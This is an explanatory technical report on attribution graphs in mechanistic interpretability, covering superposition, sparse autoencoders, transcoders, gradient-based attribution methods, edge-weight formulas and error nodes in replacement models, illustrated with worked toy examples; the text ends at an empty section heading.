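# Attribution graphs: tracing how a neural network computes an output through its features

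## Features, circuits and attribution

An attribution graph maps how a neural network computed one particular output. Its nodes include features, which are small units of the network's internal activity, and its arrows are weighted by how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. The graphs come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what neural networks do by the mechanisms inside them. Most of the graphs describe large language models. Developers design the training process of such a model but not the mechanisms that training produces (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*), so researchers have to work out those mechanisms afterwards.

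### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters, and outputs one new token at a time. It first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called the token's embedding. Each token position then has its own vector, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which all layers communicate. It may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

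Two kinds of layer alternate. One kind, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, processes each token position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. The neuron's output scales a fixed vector, which the layer adds to the stream.

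An attention layer moves information between positions using several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head has two separable parts. The query-key (QK) part compares the current position with earlier ones and produces an attention pattern, the set of weights that determines how much the head reads from each position. The output-value (OV) part determines what the head copies from those positions. The head adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ to position i, where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, A is the attention pattern and W is a fixed matrix. If A is held constant, the head's output is a linear function of what it reads, and the calculations in attribution graphs rely on this linearity.

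In very small models, the split between looking and copying can make a head promote wrong phrases along with right ones. Suppose a head looks back at "keep" from both "in" and "at", and what it copies raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". This helps the model complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But as Elhage and colleagues observe, the head must then also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it copies the same information from "keep" whichever word it looks back from.

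After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit relative to the others, the more probable it is as the next token.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons seem like the obvious units for explaining a network's computation, and they served fairly well in image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle or to dog heads in any pose. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, though not because of some subtle feature that cats and cars share. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They are a particular problem for tracing connections, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, that one weight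 stands for 25 possible connections.

In language models the problem is worse. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) puts it flatly: one can very rarely interpret an individual neuron as sensitive to some concept. Larger units are no way out, since Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are polysemantic too and that whole layers seem too coarse. (Neurons still have their uses, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, allow that graphs built from them can give useful insights.)

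The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting those directions overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was rarely active, it kept all five, with their directions arranged like the points of a pentagon.

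Neighbouring points of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along a neighbour's direction is 0.31 even though the neighbour is inactive. This false signal is called interference. The network can remove it by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero, which leaves 0.69 of the true signal. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, the inactive feature between them reads 0.62, while the active ones read only 0.19 each. The subtraction then leaves 0.31 for the inactive feature and sets both active ones to zero. If features are rarely active, such errors are also rare, and the extra capacity outweighs them.

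How far this carries over to real models is less certain. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. However, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites work that found signs of superposition in a language model's early layers.

### Finding features

If features are directions, and not neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. Most use sparse dictionary learning, usually in the form of a sparse autoencoder: a small separate network that learns to copy a language model's internal activity while using only a few of its own units at a time. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it mainly to two small models of the Pythia family. Their autoencoder takes an activation vector x and computes

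c = ReLU(Mx + b),

which gives one number, usually zero, for each feature in the dictionary. It then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of the features' directions,

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term penalises the difference between x and its reconstruction x̂. The second penalises the total activity of the features, c, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. The constant α sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

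To check whether the features were interpretable, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from texts that activated it, then use the description to predict the feature's activity on other texts. A feature's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. On average, the learned features scored better than single dimensions of the residual stream and directions from older statistical methods, although the advantage shrank with depth and nearly disappeared in the final layer. Individual scores varied a lot. Among the first five features of one early layer, a feature for the letter W scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored below zero. Interpretability is therefore a matter of degree here, and a feature's label is always a summary written by a person or a model. In this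 report, a feature means a unit of a model's internal activity that responds to a recognisable property of the input or promotes a recognisable output.

Every feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The more the residual stream points along the encoder vector, the more strongly the feature activates. When the feature is active, it adds its decoder vector, scaled by its activation, to the stream. Cunningham's autoencoder used the same vector for both purposes, but most later autoencoders use separate ones. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) examines both vectors in the model Llama-3.1-8B. The encoder vectors of early features often lined up with a coherent group of input tokens, but their decoder vectors almost never lined up with a coherent group of output tokens. Looking only at the decoder vectors would therefore have revealed little meaning in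 the early features. By the final layer the pattern had reversed, and more than half of the decoder vectors promoted a coherent group of output tokens.

Ameisen and colleagues take the features for their graphs from transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but are trained to approximate an MLP layer's computation rather than reconstruct its activations.

### Circuits

A list of features does not explain how a model computes one feature from another. Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that circuits, which are sets of features and the weighted connections between them, provide this explanation. In InceptionV1, for example, they observed curve detectors that used simpler curve detectors from the previous layer. A year later, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* applied the idea to language models, starting with toy transformers of at most two layers. These models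 had no MLP layers because the researchers had had much less success in understanding them.

### Direct effects, indirect effects and interventions

One part of a model can affect another directly or indirectly. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which was early in applying this distinction to language models, introduces it with a medical example. A drug acts on an illness directly, but it may also cause headaches, and the aspirin that patients take for the headaches may affect the illness too, which gives the drug an indirect effect. In an attribution graph, a feature's direct effect travels through the residual stream, or through attention heads that carry it to another position, without passing through any other feature. An indirect effect passes through at least one other feature. A feature can have a large effect on the output even when almost none of that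 effect is direct.

Researchers measure these effects in two ways. The first is attribution. They run the model once, record its activity, and use that record and the model's weights to calculate how much each part contributed to each later part. This doesn't change anything in the model, and one run can give contributions for many features.

The second is intervention, which means changing something inside the model and running it again. Ablating a feature sets its activation to zero. Steering sets it to another chosen value, such as several times its normal strength or its negative. Activation patching replaces a component's activity with its activity on a different prompt. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that responds to apostrophes, the logit of "s" fell most, as one would expect of a feature that helps to write "let's". Liu and Deng ablated many features whose decoder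 vectors pointed to a clear group of tokens. Removing such a feature typically changed the logit of its top token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, against 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features of the same size.

Interventions give stronger evidence of cause than attributions do, but their results can depend on the type of intervention. Suppose an output is 1 only when a component and the rest of the model are both in their normal state, and 0 otherwise. Knocking out the component in a normal run lowers the output to 0, which suggests the component is essential, but restoring it in a run where everything else is disrupted leaves the output at 0, which suggests it has no effect. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the gap between the two results an interaction effect, and they found that it can be large in practice. When they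 ranked attention heads by each method, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task whose paired prompts differed by one word, but 0.15 on a task where GPT-2 medium had to name the person receiving something.

In the smaller GPT-2, some attention heads are known to act as backups on the same naming task. Patching one of them alone changes little, but they take over when researchers disable the heads that normally do the job. A small measured effect therefore does not prove that a component is unimportant.

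### An attribution graph in words

An attribution graph, in the sense of Ameisen and colleagues, is a directed graph for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active on that prompt, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes, which stand for whatever part of a layer's output the features failed to reproduce. Each edge carries an attribution, the direct contribution of one node to another. For an edge that starts at a feature, this is the feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. (Some recent papers, among them Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, and Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, use the same name for graphs between tokens, which are a different object.)

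Ameisen and colleagues studied an 18-layer language model that completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% confidence. Their graph for this prompt has two main paths. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and leads to features that promote naming a sport, which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports alike. The other starts at the name and runs through features for Michael Jordan to features about basketball, which have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

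An edge's weight is the source feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target feature. In a hypothetical example, if a Michael Jordan feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a basketball feature has a strength of 0.5, the edge between them has a weight of 2. If the Jordan feature is inactive on a prompt, the graph for that prompt doesn't include the edge.

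Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, treat such a graph as a source of hypotheses to test by intervening in the original model. The Jordan graph implies that the two paths work in parallel, so suppressing one should weaken the answer but have little effect on the other path. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "sport" features and the "Michael Jordan" features in turn. Each time, the logit for "basketball" changed a great deal, while the features on the other path changed much less.

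## Tracing a feature's activity back to earlier features

To weight an edge, researchers have to decide how much of a downstream feature's activity came from each upstream feature. This is easy when the downstream value is a weighted sum. If y = 3x₁ + 2x₂, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5, then x₁ contributes 6 and x₂ contributes 10, which add up to y. But a downstream feature in a language model is usually not a weighted sum of upstream features, because the computation between them includes attention patterns, MLP neurons and normalisation steps (which rescale the residual stream before it enters a layer), and these all respond nonlinearly to their inputs.

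### Gradient times activation

The gradient of y with respect to x is the rate at which y changes when x changes slightly. In a weighted sum, the gradient with respect to each input is that input's weight, so multiplying the gradient by the input's value gives the input's contribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the same product a reasonable starting point for deep networks. The product also takes little computation, because backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train networks, finds the gradient of one output with respect to every earlier part of the network in a single backward pass.

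Researchers often use this idea to approximate activation patching. Suppose they want to know how some measure m of the output would change if they replaced an activation a with its value a′ on another prompt. They can estimate the change, without running the patched model, as

(a′ − a) × (gradient of m with respect to a).

This method is called attribution patching. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every activation in the model at once (Marks, Rager et al., 2024, *Sparse Feature Circuits*). Setting a′ to zero estimates the effect of an ablation as the negative of the gradient times the activation.

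The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same from a to a′. It can fail when the function flattens out, which is called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though f would be 0 if x were 0.

Ablation can fail in the same way. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes an output that rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs equal 1, both gradients are zero, and removing either input changes nothing because the other keeps the output at its maximum. Thresholds cause a different error in gradient times input. A ReLU unit with a bias of −10 outputs nothing until its input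 exceeds 10. As the input passes 10, the product jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10, although the output has barely moved.

The accuracy of attribution patching varies a lot in practice. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared it with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which a model has to name the person who receives an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the two was 0.006, so the estimates were practically useless there. Marks and colleagues had better results with sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, a far smaller model. Their estimates were accurate except in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where they were too low.

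### Integrated gradients

In the saturation example, the gradient at x = 2 is zero, but the gradient on the way there is not. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. The contribution of input i is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (average gradient with respect to xᵢ along the line).

Between 0 and 2, the gradient of f is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in f. For any continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere, the contributions add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

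Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but methods that satisfy it can divide that sum differently among the inputs. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two inputs, outputs 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₁. A method from economics, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on, attributes one half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

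Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients to build what they call sparse feature circuits. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, then rewrote each of these vectors as a sum of features plus an error term, so that backpropagation would produce a gradient for every feature. On pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", they measured how strongly the model preferred "are" to "is". To estimate each feature's effect on this preference, they averaged its gradient over ten points between its values on the two prompts. They kept the features whose estimated effect passed a threshold.

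They scored an edge from an upstream feature u to a downstream feature d as

(gradient of m with respect to d) × (gradient of d with respect to u) × (u′ − u),

using plain gradients this time. Where part of the route from u to d ran through another node in the graph, they subtracted that part to avoid counting it twice. The score estimates how much u affects the output by way of d.

One of the resulting circuits covers sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verb forms. Others detect the boundary of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number to the clause's end. To keep this circuit readable, Marks and colleagues chose a high threshold, which left 86 nodes. When they set everything outside the circuit to average values, the circuit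 retained only 21% of the model's performance on the task.

Integrated gradients needs a backward pass for every point on the line, and two nodes can't share a pass if one feeds into the other, so the amount of computation also grows with the depth of the model. Marks and colleagues could use it because their models were small.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation uses a single backward pass with modified rules. It starts with a quantity at the output, such as a logit, and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions. It repeats this for each earlier layer, while trying to keep the total constant. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the original rules amount to gradient times input, up to a scaling factor, so this idea is not enough by itself, and the method's usefulness depends on how the rules handle each nonlinear step.

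Jafari and colleagues use rules that turn these steps into multiplication by a constant. They hold attention weights and normalisation denominators fixed at their values on the prompt, and they treat activation functions similarly. For example, the SiLU function multiplies its input x by a factor σ(x) between 0 and 1. At x = 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The true gradient is 1.09, because changing x also changes the factor, so gradient times activation gives 2.18, which is more than the whole output. If the factor is held constant, the gradient is 0.88 and the product is 1.76, which equals the output.

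Multiplying two varying quantities requires another rule. In 3 × 2 = 6, gradient times value assigns 6 to each factor, or 12 in total. The "half rule" halves each attribution, so they sum to 6.

These changes affect only the backward pass, so the model's output stays the same (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). Jafari and colleagues put the modified gradient into the attribution patching formula. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, this raised the correlation with real patching from 0.006 to 0.956. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, their method was about as good as integrated gradients. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on the same kind of task in Llama 3.1 8B, a model more than a hundred times larger. Relevance propagation did better in almost all settings and used one backward pass instead of ten, but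 it brought no improvement for sparse autoencoder features of the residual stream.

Sundararajan and colleagues object to relevance propagation because it can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. This objection seems less serious when the aim is to explain how a network works internally, since two such networks may work differently. Still, the choice of what to hold constant is a convention, and the main support for it is that the results agree with patching experiments.

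### Making the path linear

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder instead of looking for a better way to pass credit through the layer. The transcoder's features stand in for the layer's nonlinear computation, so deriving an edge weight takes only a few steps.

A transcoder feature has the activation ReLU(e · x + b), where x is the vector the feature reads from the residual stream, e is its encoder vector and b is a bias. When the feature is active, ReLU leaves its input unchanged, so the activation is e · x plus a constant. Since x is the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, e · x splits into one term for the embedding and one for each layer's output.

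The next step is to replace the output of each earlier MLP layer with the output of its transcoder, which is a sum of decoder vectors scaled by their features' activations. A source feature with activation a and decoder vector d then contributes

a × (d · e)

to a target feature at the same token position. Only a depends on the prompt. The dot product depends on the trained weights, and it is large when the source writes in the direction that the target reads.

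A source can also affect the target through an attention head, in which case it contributes a × Aᵢⱼ × (Wd · e), where Aᵢⱼ is the head's attention weight and W is its matrix. To keep the contribution proportional to a, Dunefsky and colleagues freeze the attention pattern at its values on the prompt, which leaves out any effect the source has on that pattern. They also treat normalisation as multiplication by a constant.

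The method computes gradient times activation, the product that failed on saturated functions. It works here because the computation between the two features is now linear, so the gradient is constant and there is no flat region where the product would miss a contribution. The remaining nonlinearity is in the features' own activation functions.

To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature, compute how much each earlier feature and attention head contributes to it, keep the few that contribute most, and repeat the process from each of those. They then merge the resulting paths into a graph.

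### The edge-weight formula

Ameisen and colleagues follow the same logic but use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

aₛ × Σ_ℓ (dₛ,ℓ · J_ℓ eₜ).

Here aₛ is the source's activation on the prompt, eₜ is the target's encoder vector, and dₛ,ℓ is the decoder vector the source uses to write to layer ℓ. The sum runs over every layer that the source writes to before the target reads, starting with the source's own. If features wrote only to their own layer, the sum would have one term.

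The remaining factor, J_ℓ, is the frozen Jacobian. A Jacobian is a table of the gradients of each number in one vector with respect to each number in another. This one converts the direction that the target reads into the matching direction at the layer and token position where the source writes. To compute it, Ameisen and colleagues apply stop-gradients to the original model's MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators. A stop-gradient leaves a value unchanged in the forward pass but makes backpropagation treat it as a constant.

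With these parts frozen, information can cross a layer only by staying in the residual stream, which leaves it unchanged, or by passing through an attention head, which multiplies it by an attention weight and a matrix. The Jacobian is the sum over every possible sequence of these steps, apart from constant scaling by normalisation.

For example, suppose the source and target are at the same position, the source writes to one layer, and d · e is 0.3. Suppose also that one head attends from this position to itself with weight 0.5, and that the head's matrix turns d into a vector whose dot product with e is 0.4. The connection strength is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Every path between different positions includes at least one head, because the residual stream alone doesn't connect them.

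The number of paths grows quickly. A model with eight heads per layer has nine ways to cross each layer even on a one-token prompt, so there are 729 paths across three layers. Backpropagation sums the contributions of all these paths without listing them.

The formula also makes the target's incoming edges add up to its pre-activation, the value that goes into its activation function, apart from a constant added by the biases. This is because everything else in the residual stream at the target's position came from a token embedding, a feature or an error node, and each of these reaches the target by linear steps. The dot product of the stream with eₜ is therefore the sum of their separate contributions. The edges of Marks and colleagues don't have this property, because they measure effects on the final output. An edge in an attribution graph measures only the effect on its target, so a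 large edge may lead to a feature that has almost no effect on the output.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) combines transcoder features with relevance propagation. The paper studies how training a language model to reason at length changes the model, so the features represent only the difference between the MLP layers before and after that training. The original MLP layers stay in place, and relevance propagation carries the attributions through them.

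Hu and colleagues traced one case in which the model had just worked out that the answer to a mathematics problem was 70 and then wrote "Wait". The graph had no meaningful attribution from the token "70" and no features that checked the answer. But since the edges ran through the original MLP layers, they could not say whether those layers were themselves doing some checking. Replacing whole MLP layers with transcoders avoids this ambiguity, but the transcoders then have to approximate much more of the model.

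### One backward pass per target

In practice nobody computes edges one at a time. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe the procedure they used on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters:

1. Run the model on the prompt, record which features are active, and freeze the attention patterns, normalisation denominators and feature activations.
2. Choose a target feature and insert its encoder vector as the gradient at the point where the feature reads the residual stream. If the target is an output token, use the vector that converts the residual stream into that token's logit, minus the average of these vectors over the vocabulary.
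3. Backpropagate from there to the start of the model.
4. For each upstream node, take the dot product of the gradient at the place where the node writes and the vector that it wrote. For a feature, this vector is its decoder vector times its activation.

One backward pass computes all the edges into one target, however many sources there are. Building the whole graph takes one pass for each active feature and each output token. Ameisen and colleagues report about a hundred active features per token position. At that rate, a 20-token prompt takes roughly 2,000 backward passes, although its graph may have millions of edges.

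This takes little time even for fairly large models. Hanna and Ameisen computed incoming edges for at most 7,500 features per graph, and each graph took a few seconds for the smallest model and a minute or two for the largest.

### Exact on one input

Hanna and Ameisen call the resulting direct effects exact, given the frozen attention patterns and normalisation. This applies to the prompt used to make the graph. A toy network with three features, A, B and C, shows how the edges can mislead when something changes.

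A has an activation of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to C, so the edge from A to C has a weight of 2.0. B has an activation of 2 and a connection of strength −0.25 to C, so its edge has a weight of −0.5. An error node adds 0.5. C's pre-activation is therefore 2.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0.

C's activation equals its pre-activation if that is above a threshold of 1, and is zero otherwise. Ameisen and colleagues use this kind of activation function, called JumpReLU. Here C's activation is 2.0 and its connection to the output has a strength of 1.5, so it contributes 3.0. A also connects directly to the output, with a strength of 0.25, and contributes 1.0. The output is 4.0, and every edge is correct.

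Halving A's activation to 2 lowers C's pre-activation to 1.0, which is not above the threshold, so C switches off. The output is then 0.5, all of it from A's direct contribution. Calculating from the edges would instead give an output of 2.0, because it would treat C as still active at 1.0 and contributing 1.5.

| A's activation | C's pre-activation | C's activation | Output predicted from edges | Actual output |
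|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction is right for small changes but wrong once C crosses its threshold. It happens to be right again when A is removed completely, so an experimenter who only ablated A would miss the error. Ameisen and colleagues compare their linearised model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate farther away.

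Integrated gradients would not solve this. As A rises from 0 to 4, the gradient of the output with respect to A is 0.25 while C is off and 1.0 while C is on. The average gradient is 0.625, so the method attributes 2.5 to A, but the output rises by 4.0. The missing 1.5 is the jump in the output when C switches on, which the gradients don't capture. Completeness, the property that attributions sum to the change in output, fails here because it holds only for continuous functions.

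Features that are inactive on the prompt can cause errors too. Suppose A also suppresses a fourth feature, D, strongly enough to keep it off. D would not appear in the graph, so no edge would show that halving A might switch D on.

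## Transcoders: the learned features used as nodes

The edge-weight formula relies on features that stand in for an MLP layer's computation. A sparse autoencoder doesn't supply them, because it decomposes a representation, the activation vector that it rebuilds. A transcoder decomposes a computation: it takes the vector that enters an MLP layer and predicts the vector that leaves it. Dunefsky and colleagues train transcoders to minimise

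‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where x is the layer's input, TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction and z lists the activations of its features. As in an autoencoder, the second term pushes most activations to zero.

Suppose a researcher has autoencoder features from before and after an MLP layer, and wants to know whether an earlier feature for Polish surnames activates a certain later feature. Each autoencoder feature usually involves a very large number of neurons, so the answer depends on the state of all those neurons on the prompt. Patching may reveal a strong connection on one prompt, but it won't show whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames fail to activate it in other sentences. A transcoder feature reads from before the layer and writes after it, so there are no neurons in between to analyse.

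This convenience does not seem to make the features harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder, both trained on the same layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which was which. They saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. *DifFRACT* (2026) made a more controlled comparison in the image generator FLUX.1, using transcoders and autoencoders that differed only in their training objective. The transcoders' trade-off between sparsity and accuracy was as good as the autoencoders' or slightly better in all six settings.

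The main drawback is that a transcoder can predict a layer's output correctly using a different method from the layer's own. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, notes that autoencoders don't have this risk because their features only describe what the activations contain. Olah's example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. It needs two ReLU units per number, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a transcoder trained on varied inputs found almost exactly these units. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder now developed a feature that detected this input and produced its whole output. The original layer has no such feature, but the sparsity penalty favours it because one active feature replaces three.

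Olah could remove the false feature by also penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. In real models, the two Jacobians often match poorly. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that transcoder features resembling a single neuron agreed fairly well with the layer's Jacobian and tended to reappear when they repeated the training. The other features agreed much less well and reappeared much less often.

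### The cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which they train on all layers of a model together. The activations of its features at layer ℓ are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ),

where x_ℓ is the residual stream, each row of the matrix E_ℓ is a feature's encoder vector, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The CLT then predicts the output of MLP layer ℓ from the features of that layer and every earlier one:

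ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + D_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ.

Each column of D_{k→ℓ} is the decoder vector through which one feature at layer k writes to layer ℓ. A feature at the first layer of an 18-layer model therefore has up to 18 decoder vectors, all scaled by the same activation. In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), only the last term of the sum remains.

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss adds up the squared errors over all layers:

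Σ_ℓ ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖²,

where y_ℓ is the true MLP output. The sparsity penalty adds up a cost for every feature i at every layer:

λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖d_{ℓ,i}‖ · a_{ℓ,i}).

Here d_{ℓ,i} is all the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end into one vector, and λ and c are constants. Multiplying by the length of d_{ℓ,i} stops the CLT from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and enlarging decoder vectors to compensate. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Since tanh(3) is already 0.995, doubling a strong activation adds almost nothing to the penalty, while switching on another feature can add up to λ. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features.

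Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on their 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Larger CLTs reconstructed the MLP outputs better, and their features scored higher on automated tests of interpretability. The largest ones had these properties:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
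| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |

The CLT for Haiku has three times as many features and uses more of them on each token, yet its error is nearly twice as large. A graph for Haiku therefore tends to leave more of the computation unexplained.

### Replacement models and error nodes

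A replacement model keeps the original model's attention layers but replaces the MLP outputs with a trained CLT's predictions. This is a demanding test of the CLT because an error at one layer changes the residual stream that later features take as input, and the CLT was not trained on such altered streams.

For the largest CLT on the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most probable next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues excluded trivial tokens by counting only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the AI company Goodfire reports a token accuracy of 59% for a CLT with about 590,000 features, trained on GPT-2 Small.

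If the replacement model gives a different answer from the original, it can't explain the original's answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. Besides freezing attention patterns and normalisation denominators, they add back, for each MLP layer and token position, the part of the output that the CLT missed,

error = y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ.

For example, if an MLP layer outputs (2.0, 1.0) and the CLT predicts (1.7, 1.1), the error is (0.3, −0.1). After this correction, all activations and logits in the local replacement model equal those in the original model.

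Each error vector becomes an error node in the graph, and its edges to later features follow essentially the same formula as other edges. An error node has no incoming edges because no feature accounts for it, so a researcher cannot trace a path back past it.

Even an untrained transcoder would give an exact local replacement model, because the error nodes would contain almost everything the MLP layers wrote, so the exact match is not evidence that the CLT is good. The quality of a CLT depends on how much of the computation runs through its features and whether those features respond to changes as the original model does.

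On unusual text, most of the nodes can be error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request, written with jumbled letters and random capitals, for an Office macro that steals passwords. Haiku refused. Features related to refusal were active where its reply began, but almost all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes. The graph therefore could not show what had triggered the refusal, which a safety researcher might well want to know.

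Ordinary prompts can have the same problem. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint replication of the method, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. They report that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

### Shorter paths

The main reason for letting features write to several layers is to simplify the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT and a set of PLTs with 10 million features each. On a prompt that asks for an analogy between capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps in the CLT's graph and 3.7 in the PLTs'.

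Much of the difference comes from repetition. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the 18-layer model's PLT graph contains a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, features at layer 1 replace the whole chain.

A model may write the same information at several layers to offset the growth of the residual stream. In many transformers the stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, and normalisation divides it by its overall size before each layer reads it. Information written at strength 1 when the stream has size 10 makes up a tenth of what the next layer reads. Once the stream has grown to 100, that information makes up only a hundredth, unless later layers write it again. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for each of these additions, but a CLT can represent them all with one.

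Collapsing the chain also makes tracing more reliable. If a PLT at one layer hasn't learned a Copenhagen feature, the path breaks there and the researcher can't follow it back to the input.

But the chain may be the model's real mechanism. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

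### Skipped steps

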